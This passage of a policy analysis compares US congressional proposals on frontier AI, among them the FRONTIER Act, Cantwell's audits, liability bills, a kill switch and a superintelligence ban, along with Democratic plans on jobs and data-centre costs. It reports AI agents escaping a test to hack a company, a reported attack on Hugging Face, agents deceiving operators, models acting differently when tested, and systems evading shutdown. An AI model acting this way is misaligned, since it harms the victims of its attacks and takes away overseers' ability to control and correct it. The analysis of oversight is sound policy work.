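But suppose the developer also spends $3 billion a year on AI. Over three years it would have $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending, just short of the top group. It would need only an annual audit of whether it had followed its own plan, whereas the June draft would have required someone licensed by the government to judge twice a year whether the plan was good enough.

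The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, those models would be outside the law until Congress changed it.

The emergency power is the most important addition. The commerce secretary could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Stealing the hospital's records would probably not qualify, since it is unlikely to injure 50 people or cost $1 billion, but agents switching off intensive care units in several cities might. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

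The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify its order, and could challenge a final order in court. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause may be a response to the Fable affair. On 12 June, eight days after the draft came out, the administration had used export controls against Anthropic, and Bullock complained that the law gave the company no due process. Of the two sponsors, Trahan got a legal power to stop a dangerous model, and Obernolte got limits on how officials could use it.

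The preemption clause became narrower but lost its end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill says the clause is aimed at frontier safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. This is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock wanted, and it should spare California's laws on training data and watermarks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed some of the changes but found a gap in the timetable. Its president, Brad Carson, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support him. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, the government would have had until the end of June to set up a channel for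 incident reports, and developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their plans and hire their first auditors. The six-monthly assessments would have started even later, because officials would first have had to license assessors. For most of a year, a Californian developer might have had fewer safety duties than before.

Carson also objected that developers themselves would decide whether to release a risky model. The bill calls for enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company that stands to earn billions from a release has a reason to rate the benefits highly. The outside assessor provides some check, since it could tell officials that the protection was inadequate and would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill itself does not penalise a company for rejecting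 an assessor's advice in less urgent cases, so the Commerce Department would have to settle that in later rules.

ARI also noticed that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had at least protected employees who reported a breach of federal AI law, but Bullock considered that protection too weak because dangerous work can be legal.

### Trahan's rewrite after the election

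Obernolte wanted a hearing on the FRONTIER Act after the House returned in November. He thought the separate bills could then come back together for a floor vote in December. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. There is no sign that a hearing or a vote had taken place by 4 December. Congress was then debating whether to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill, but the proposals Lau and colleagues listed for that bill did not include the FRONTIER Act. If the House and Senate do not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

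Trahan has already begun to change it. According to a November Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one and widen the duty to report incidents. It would also set new disclosure and audit rules for developers that let AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

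The new preemption rule would change the bargain more than the other additions. If federal law gave a company 72 hours to report an incident and California gave it 24, California's deadline would still apply. A national company would have to meet the strictest rule in any state, so a few states with strict rules could set the standard for the whole industry. Courts would also have to decide what "less strict" meant when a state required faster reports but had easier audits.

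Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported them, and Trahan may go ahead without him. He had accepted audits, fines and an emergency power in return for a single national rule, but the rewrite keeps those concessions and removes most of the national rule. He may be holding out for a better offer.

### The price of an early deal

Trahan lost the support of her party's own AI commission by making the deal early. The bill she put her name to in July would permanently preempt some state laws, and Republicans can quote it against her if she objects to permanent preemption in negotiations next year.

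She also gained three Republican sponsors for outside assessments, 72-hour incident reports and a government power to halt the training of a model. Those Republicans will find it harder to call these ideas extreme in 2027. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, spoke at the conference where Obernolte described his plans. He said large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits, and he thought Congress could move quickly on them.

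The case does not prove that settling early works, because the settlement never became law. Trahan had made a deal with one Republican, who could not get it a vote. The Republican leaders who controlled the schedule had not agreed to it, and Mike Johnson sent members home for seven weeks in September. A quick vote would not have brought the summer's incidents under the new rules either, because the first safety plans would not have been due until July 2027 even if Trump had signed the bill in July 2026.

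That long lead time is the best argument against waiting. If Democrats wait for a president who accepts stricter terms and pass a similar law in early 2029, developers might not have to publish plans until 2030. If they pass a compromise in mid-2027, the plans would be due in 2028, though the rules might be weaker.

In January Obernolte will be in the minority and will have to decide whether to compromise. Democrats can pass Trahan's new version in the House without him, but Senate Republicans or Trump could still stop it. An Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix found that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That may help the bill, but respondents did not have to choose between federal and state rules.

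The sponsors could close one gap without renegotiating the whole deal by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began. Companies already comply with California's law, so this would require little extra work from them, and it would answer ARI's complaint about the timetable. It would not settle the larger disagreement over whether a state may go further than Congress once the federal rules are working.

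## Rival Democratic plans for the most powerful AI systems

Lori Trahan negotiated the FRONTIER Act with a Republican before most of her party had decided what it wanted, and she has also proposed a separate bill on liability. Other Democrats' proposals range from audits to a ban on superintelligence. Some of these plans are detailed enough to show whom they would affect, while others are only a sentence or two long.

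### Cantwell's audits before release

Maria Cantwell's plan is the surest of a hearing, because she is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January. She published it on 7 October 2026 as six principles, without the text of a bill. An aide said it might become more than one bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The part on frontier AI, summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would work like this:

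1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes technical standards for American industry, would set measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape from secure test environments.
2. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously.
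3. Before a developer released a model, an independent auditor would have to confirm that it met the standards.
4. Developers would have to disclose serious risks and report incidents, including any loss of control over autonomous agents.

Developers would also have to give testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell's aide told Roll Call that government experts might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators.

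Cantwell had been more cautious earlier in the year. In March she said she was "committed" to a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). She also co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have NIST's AI centre write voluntary testing standards. The October plan would make the standards compulsory.

Cantwell's staff have not decided how to enforce her plan's requirements, though an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that Cantwell's introduction says companies should not release a model before an audit, but her section on auditing does not repeat this condition. If the final bill left it out, a company that failed its audit could release the model anyway and contest the penalty later.

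The best argument for the plan is that the government already employs some of the people it needs. Cantwell wants the national laboratories to help lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Scientists who work on nuclear weapons can judge whether a model's answer about those weapons is dangerous. Few private auditors could do that or would be allowed to see the relevant secrets.

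### Lawsuits and an off switch

Trahan published the discussion draft of her CLAIM Act on the same day as Cantwell's plan. The draft would create a federal right to sue over AI actions that would be unlawful if a person took them, making it easier for third parties to take a developer to court, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Such suits are difficult now because a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into usually has no contract with the agent's developer, and courts have rarely had to decide what the developer owes it. The draft would leave state liability laws in force.

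Victims would enforce the CLAIM Act themselves, so it would not need a new agency or officials who understand the latest model, and it would still work under a president who disliked regulating AI. But Trahan will have to deal with intent, because hacking is a crime when someone deliberately enters a computer without permission, and lawyers will dispute whether an AI agent can do anything deliberately.

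Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy avoid part of this problem by basing liability on what people knew. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Anyone who knowingly operated an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable. The bill covers only hacking, so it is narrower than Trahan's, but it could send an executive to prison.

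Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, backs the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Associated Press, it would require certain AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems if there is a breach. The companies would control the switch themselves, whereas the switch that Britain's Cabinet Office rejected would have been controlled by ministers. That makes the proposal hard to oppose, since few companies want to argue that they should be free to run a system they cannot turn off. Its weakness is that a developer can shut down its own data centre but not a copy of the model that someone has stolen or downloaded.

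### An agency like the FDA, or a charter like a bank's

Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk. He argues that corporations should not be the only ones deciding how AI is deployed and for what purposes.

A drug company must submit a plan to the FDA before testing a new medicine on people, and the FDA has 30 days to put the trial on hold. Before selling the medicine, the company must prove to the FDA that it is safe and effective. If Congress copied this for AI, developers would have to show that their models were safe, instead of officials having to show that they were dangerous, which is the strongest argument for such an agency. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, also recommends licensing the most advanced systems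 and putting the burden of proof on developers. El-Sayed has not said whether his agency would need to approve tests inside a laboratory, and his emphasis on deployment suggests it might not.

The National Law Review lists a federal charter for AI companies among the Democrats' proposals, without naming a sponsor. A charter would regulate the company more than the model. A new national bank must satisfy a federal regulator about its managers, business plan and capital before it can open. Examiners then inspect it for as long as it operates, and the regulator can remove its managers or close it. Examiners could inspect an AI company's laboratory in the same way, without waiting for a model to be ready for release. The regulator could also require the company to hold reserves to cover damage it might cause.

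Closely copying the banking system for AI would cause a dispute among Democrats, because national banks are exempt from some state laws and a chartered AI company would want the same exemption.

### The ban and the pause

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence in early September. The bill would, according to AI Central's newsletter piece *A Look At The Facts*, bar anyone from developing or deploying a system that matched or exceeded human performance across broad areas of thought, or that could evade a command to shut down. All other advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety standards and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that did.

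The bill covers more than superintelligence as usually defined, because it would also apply to systems that only match people. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI launched a new model and its president, Greg Brockman, declared "the AGI era", meaning AI about as capable as people. If he is right, Sanders and Casar's bill would ban a product already on sale.

Their strongest evidence comes from the companies. Sanders said that developers had promised to stop if they lost control of their systems but had not stopped after the summer's incidents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that developers were warning that success might end human life, and compared this to "playing Russian roulette".

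The bill had no cosponsors or endorsements when Sanders and Casar announced it, but the idea of a pause has gained some support since. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence as the party's "Day 1" priority, and Casar agreed. Gary Marcus, a researcher who shares their fears, opposes a permanent ban because he finds it too broad. He would prefer a regulated pause under an independent safety authority.

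| Plan | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | State laws | Main cost to companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cantwell's framework | Developing or releasing a model that could cause catastrophic harm | Meet federal standards, pass an audit before release, report incidents | Undecided. NIST would write the standards | Not addressed | Audits and slower releases |
| CLAIM Act | Harm from conduct that would be unlawful for a person | Pay damages | Courts, when victims sue | Remain in force | Damages, insurance, lawyers |
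| AI Kill Switch Act | Running a covered system | Keep the ability to stop it | Not reported | Not reported | Building and maintaining shutdown controls |
| Agency like the FDA | Probably deployment | Satisfy the agency | New independent agency | Undecided | Preparing evidence, waiting for decisions |
| Federal charter | Operating as an AI company | Obtain a charter and keep to its terms | Federal supervisor | Undecided | Permanent supervision, perhaps reserves |
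| Sanders and Casar | Any advanced development | Stop until standards exist, never build a banned system | New cabinet-level agency and criminal courts | Not reported | Lost products and revenue |

### How each plan would handle an escaped agent

Suppose a developer tests how well its new model can hack. On a Saturday, agents running the model escape the test environment and reach the internet. They break into a parcel company, copy its customers' records and disable its booking system for two days. The company loses $3 million, and nobody is hurt.

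The main national safeguard is currently September's voluntary accord, which creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

Cantwell's audit would not have taken place before the test, because the developer was not yet ready to release the model. But her standards would also apply during development and would have to cover agents escaping from test environments. A tester with access to the laboratory might have found the internet connection if NIST had written a rule precise enough to check. Bank-style examiners might have found it too. An agency modelled closely on the FDA could have required a plan for the test and rejected it.

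The pause would have prevented the test if it had begun before the developer trained the model. Under the CLAIM Act, the threat of a lawsuit might have persuaded the developer to take precautions, but the act would not have required any particular one. A kill-switch law would have required the developer to have a working way to stop the agents.

The kill switch would be the most useful of these measures during the Saturday attack, but only if somebody noticed the attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over four days in July, according to AI Central. Cantwell wants a secure line to Beijing for incidents that threaten either country, so an attack on a parcel company's booking system would not qualify. A federal order to stop the model would also be unlikely under the FRONTIER Act, because a $3 million loss is far below its $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

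After the attack, Cantwell's plan would require the developer to report that it had lost control of its agents and to give investigators access. She has not set a deadline for the report. She also wants to protect employees who raise safety concerns and hold companies responsible for foreseeable harm, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. The parcel company could use the CLAIM Act to sue for its $3 million. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the developer would struggle to deny knowing that its agents might hack, because it was testing exactly that. The court would instead have to decide whether the developer's precautions had been reasonable.

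A chartering authority could replace the managers responsible or withdraw the charter. Sanders and Casar's bill would impose criminal penalties if the agents had also evaded an attempt to shut them down, because it bans any system that can do so.

The scenario also shows why the definition of an incident matters. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires essential industries to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled which attacks counted, according to the think tank Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its critique of an OpenAI plan. Cantwell could avoid some of this delay by writing a simple rule into the bill, such as requiring a report whenever an agent enters a computer system outside the company without permission.

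### Can testing make development safe?

Cantwell, Trahan and Lieu could combine their proposals fairly easily, because an audit, a right to sue and a kill switch can all apply to the same company. Sanders and Casar disagree with them more deeply, because they doubt that testing can make advanced AI safe while companies keep building it.

Some evidence supports them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so testing created an opportunity for the damage as well as failing to prevent it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that as models grow more powerful, overseeing them is becoming harder, and that it is increasingly difficult to tell why they act as they do. A model might also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

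Supporters of testing can reply that a pause would not remove the need for it. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the pause ends when the new agency has standards and a way of reviewing models, so somebody still has to develop the tests. The disagreement is therefore about whether companies may continue under supervision until the tests are good enough, as Cantwell proposes, or must wait, as Sanders proposes.

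The case for waiting is strongest for automated AI research, where a system could become much more capable before outsiders finished examining the previous version. Cantwell partly recognises this, since she wants "heightened review" of systems that could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. Congress could pause only that kind of research, which would be close to Marcus's position and would cost companies far less than a full pause.

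### Would a pause help China?

The most common objection to a pause is that Chinese developers would carry on. Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected Republican from Texas, wants to "beat China to the punch" on AI. A unilateral American pause would shorten the American lead, and the pause could last a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. Once open, a new AI department would still have to hire scarce experts and write standards before it could end the pause.

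Supporters have two possible answers. One is for the United States to slow China at the same time by restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy with support in both parties. According to Lau and colleagues, a proposal for the annual defence bill would permanently bar China from buying the best American chips or using them remotely. Chinese developers could still use the chips they already have or make their own.

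The other plan is an agreement with Beijing. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate one with Xi Jinping on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Reinstatement of Jensen Huang*, a page that also lists her earlier statements. Neither country would trust a pause it could not verify. An agreement to report serious incidents would be easier to start with, because each side would benefit from the warnings even if it did not fully trust the other.

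The objection is weaker against the other plans. An audit that delayed each American model by a month would reduce the lead only slightly. A developer whose agents keep escaping is also a security risk to the United States, because other people can exploit the same flaws.

### Can officials judge a system before release?

The Cato Institute fears that Cantwell's audits could become an "FDA for AI", which would let the government block products and restrict speech. That worry is reasonable when the president treats companies as friends or enemies. The June order against Anthropic suspended its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But officials issued that order without any law on AI safety. A law could set out what officials must prove and how a company can appeal. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants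 a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter limit on officials. A draft bill it sent to members of Congress in October would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before stopping a model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. The harm would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. This threshold is similar to the FRONTIER Act's, and no incident that developers have disclosed has met it. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the judge might have to rule within hours on evidence that few people outside the company understood.

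The harder problem is having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposal that would require federal testers to evaluate a model before release but let the company release it anyway if the testers missed a deadline. If there were too few testers, such a rule would hardly slow companies down, but removing the deadline could delay a safe model for months.

The FDA manages partly because companies run and pay for the clinical trials, while its officials check the evidence. The comparison has limits, because a drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, while developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools. A single examination before release could soon be out of date. Permanent examiners or Cantwell's continuous testing would deal with this better than one-off approval.

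Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has suggested another way to find the staff, according to AI Central. He wants a testing body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the government oversees. It could pay salaries that a federal agency cannot. But the companies paying for the body could influence its judgments, so Congress would have to give the government the final say.

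### Does liability work for a catastrophe?

The CLAIM Act is weaker where the harm would be greatest, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $40 billion in damage. The expected damage is $400 million, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and a purely self-interested board would spend no more than that. The gap between these two amounts grows with the size of the disaster.

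The usual reply is compulsory insurance. The United States has required it of nuclear plants since the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, and plant operators must also contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. In return, the law caps what they owe. Insurers would inspect an AI developer before covering it and charge more if its test environments were badly secured. But they would struggle to set a price because there is no record of AI disasters, and they might refuse to cover the worst ones.

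Another answer is to threaten executives with prison, because they cannot pass a sentence on to shareholders. Hawley and Murphy rely partly on that threat. But there might be nobody left to sue after the kind of disaster Russell describes. Liability is better suited to incidents like the attack on the parcel company, the only kind developers have disclosed. A company that pays for several small escapes also has a reason to fix the fault that could cause a large one. Liability can support audits in guarding against catastrophes, but it cannot replace them.

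### What could become law in 2027–28

Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. They would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto if every member votes. Trump has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI, and has repeatedly rejected new restrictions.

Under those conditions, a superintelligence ban, a licensing agency or a federal charter is very unlikely to become law before 2029. In September the United States persuaded every G20 member to endorse principles that discourage new AI regulators, according to AI Central, so Trump would be unlikely to sign a bill creating one. Many Democrats would also oppose a ban or a pause. Sanders and Casar can still influence the debate, because a compulsory audit looks moderate beside a ban.

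Cantwell's audits could become law, but that would probably require a trade. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs her committee, has said he wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, which sounds close to an outside audit. He also wants federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, so Cantwell will have to decide whether to offer him some preemption of those rules, which drew much of the criticism of Trahan's deal. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has been working on his own AI bill without her, and its text would show how much Republicans might accept.

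Anthropic's draft could also attract Republicans, because it would preempt some state laws and let companies appeal to a judge. Charlie Bullock, the researcher who analysed Trahan's first draft, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Hawley and Murphy's bill has a better chance of passing than the CLAIM Act. It has a Republican sponsor, and several senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability at a hearing on 30 September, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Republicans who distrust regulators may find it easier to let courts punish hacking. The National Law Review's lawyers think the 60-vote rule also favours the AI Kill Switch Act. Trump might veto either bill, but he would have to explain to voters why a company should escape punishment for a cyberattack or why it shouldn't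 need the means to stop one. In an NBC exit poll reported by MeriTalk, 39% of Republican voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Congress could make a veto more awkward by adding such a measure to the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet platforms, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Republicans may not oppose him again over AI, but siding with him would be harder because the same vote would cover soldiers' pay.

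The most likely results are smaller measures. Young's bill would give NIST's AI centre a firm legal basis and have it write voluntary standards, an approach Cantwell has already supported. She and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have also jointly pressed the White House to defend hospitals, banks and other essential services from AI-assisted attacks. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican in the House, wants those defending such services to have advanced AI tools.

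Congress could also give the centre more money through the yearly spending bills, without creating any new power over companies. The money would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but if a later Congress made audits compulsory, the centre would have staff ready to carry them out.

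## Democratic plans for jobs, electricity bills and taxes

While in opposition, Democrats wrote separate plans for problems that auditing frontier models would not help with, such as jobs lost to software and rising electricity bills. They proposed a shorter working week, pay for displaced workers, several new taxes, a pause on building data centres, and a requirement that data centres pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. By early December 2026 Congress had passed only the last of these, in a bill that most House Democrats voted against.

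### The Sanders report on job losses

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (October 2025) gives the most alarming estimate, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, well over half the total. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, commissioned the report from the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where he is ranking member.

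The staff got this number by asking ChatGPT to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform, based on the federal government's job descriptions for the whole economy. The resulting model predicted job losses for 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers.

The figure is therefore a chatbot's estimate of what machines might be able to do, not a measure of what any employer has done. The inference from tasks to job losses is especially weak. The model projects that 40% of registered nurses would lose their jobs, but if software took over a nurse's record-keeping, her hospital might keep her and ask her to see more patients. The staff admitted that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and that nobody knows what will happen.

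Sanders's remedies go well beyond AI. He wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and he would make large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock and 45% of the seats on their boards. The shorter week would give employers another reason to automate, because each hour of work would cost more. Someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours costs her employer $25 an hour, but the same pay for 32 hours comes to $31.25 an hour. A "robot tax" on automation would counter that incentive.

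The report also describes unions that have already negotiated limits on AI. Dockworkers won protection against automation, and video-game testers at a Microsoft subsidiary got a commitment that AI would not harm workers. Unions can negotiate such contracts without a forecast or an act of Congress. But only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, which is why Sanders also wants to make unionizing easier.

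### What the employment data show

The best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist whom the House commission's co-chairs met in May, studies payroll records with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In their August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement across the workforce.

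The 19% is the employment gap between young people in more exposed jobs and those in less exposed ones. If both groups had started at 1,000 and the less exposed group had grown to 1,100, a 19% gap would leave 891 in the more exposed group. Companies could open such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without laying anyone off. The researchers can't rule out every other cause, such as technology companies overhiring during the pandemic and then stopping.

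Other studies measured different things and found little change. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale compared shifts in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared with those in earlier periods, such as the arrival of the internet, and found no discernible disruption. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, before companies had today's AI agents.

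These results are compatible. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so it takes 1.7 million more unemployed people to raise the unemployment rate by one percentage point. A few hundred thousand missing entry-level jobs would barely change it. Layoff counts, which some Democrats cite, are a poorer guide. The Office of Representative Foushee (2025) pointed to 153,074 job cuts that employers announced in October 2025, but that total includes cuts for every reason and does not subtract new hiring.

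So far the data offer more support for helping people who are starting their careers than for emergency measures for 100 million workers. But they can't refute a forecast that runs to 2035, and AI has improved a lot since the Danish data were collected.

### Help for displaced workers

Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, has the most developed plan for people who lose their jobs. Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren co-sponsored it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend them in downturns and create an allowance for jobseekers outside the normal system, such as gig workers. People who lose their jobs to AI could also receive "Transition Wages" while they retrain.

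Someone would have to decide whether AI caused a worker's job loss. The United States had the same difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost their jobs to imports. The Labor Department had to certify that trade had contributed to their layoffs, and Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. The layoff disclosures in Lori Trahan's June draft would have provided some of the proof that AI was the cause. Graduates who were never hired cannot show that they were laid off, so the allowance would probably suit them better than the Transition Wages.

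Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and the Republican Mike Rounds want a federal commission to study the problem first. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reports that party leaders would appoint ten members of Congress, who would then choose others, including outside experts. Under the bill's formula, Democratic leaders would pick six of the ten from January. After seven months the commission would report on likely changes in the labour market, and after 13 it would recommend laws. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, the recommendations would arrive in April 2028, during a presidential campaign.

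Google and IBM support the bill, which requires very little of them. A private commission led by Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former House speaker, is already preparing similar advice, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. A federal commission would still have one advantage, because members of Congress who helped write its recommendations might feel obliged to vote for them.

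In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund. Leading AI companies would pay into it, and the government would use the money to support workers and energy infrastructure. His office's *Kelly Releases AI for America* presents the fund as an answer to the neglected question of "how to pay for it". The announcement did not set a rate for the payments. Kelly calls the fund a partnership, while the libertarian Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* calls the payments taxes. If companies could choose whether to pay, the fund would probably run short in a bad year for the industry, which might also be a bad year for workers.

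Greg Casar would tax AI use directly, as Leddy explained in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. His bill would tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, at a rate linked to the unemployment rate, and spend the money on jobs in areas such as childcare and housing construction. Linking the tax to unemployment fits the current evidence badly, because young people can lose opportunities while national unemployment stays low, and an ordinary recession could raise the tax even though AI had not contributed to the job losses.

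### Charging data centres for electricity

American electricity prices rose more than 6% in the past year and 39% in five years, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Data centres are only one cause, but people can see them being built. A utility normally recovers the cost of new lines and substations from its customers. If it spends $300 million to connect a data centre and divides the cost among a million customers, each eventually pays $300 for something they don't use.

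Schumer has said that protecting households from these costs is a priority. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in September, would require federal energy regulators to write the protections. They would apply to data centres that need more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

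*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that supporters expect data centres to pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. If all the extra money reached the country's roughly 130 million households, each would save about $27 a year. States would decide whether to use the money to cut rates, so some families might save nothing. The bill's main purpose is to speed up power plant construction, which may lower prices more than these payments would.

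On 30 September, Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs, which got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. They thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

### A pause on building

Some Democrats support the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction of large AI data centres until federal safeguards were in place. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said Congress had "a moral obligation" to stop the expansion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. The Act would require that new data centres not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change. Read strictly, these conditions could make the pause permanent, because almost any large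 building does some harm to the environment.

Unlike the pause on AI development that Sanders and Casar proposed, this one would let companies keep training new models in the data centres they already have, so it would be a slow and indirect way to control frontier AI. Its appeal is local, and by mid-November voters had favoured limits in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). In Alhambra, California, 84% voted for a ban.

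### The tax break for equipment

Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable income in the year it starts using the equipment. Without it, the company spreads the deduction over several years. U.S. Senator Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would end this tax break for AI data centres.

Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the deductions save it $210 million in either case. The table uses the normal tax schedule for computer equipment and shows amounts in millions of dollars.

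| Year | Tax saved with bonus depreciation | Tax saved without it | Change in what the government collects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 210 | 42.0 | +168.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 67.2 | −67.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 40.3 | −40.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 24.2 | −24.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 24.2 | −24.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 12.1 | −12.1 |
| Total | 210 | 210 | 0 |

The government gets $168 million more in the first year and gives all of it back over the next five. The company loses only the use of the money in the meantime. If it could otherwise earn 8% a year, the delay costs it about $26 million in today's money, or 2.6% of the price of the servers, and few companies would cancel a project over that amount.

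Warner's bill would still raise an estimated $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036, according to *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, but annual revenue would turn negative from 2034. All three work for the Tax Foundation, which favours immediate deductions, but the arithmetic above supports their point that the change mostly brings tax forward. Democrats who want to pay for retraining indefinitely would need another source of money.

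The bill has loopholes too. A data centre would count as an AI data centre if at least 20% of it was used for AI, but the bill includes no method for measuring that share. Buildings with a high environmental rating would keep the tax break. A clause more useful to local people would make operators of sites of 25 megawatts or more report their electricity and water use, even if they had signed confidentiality agreements.

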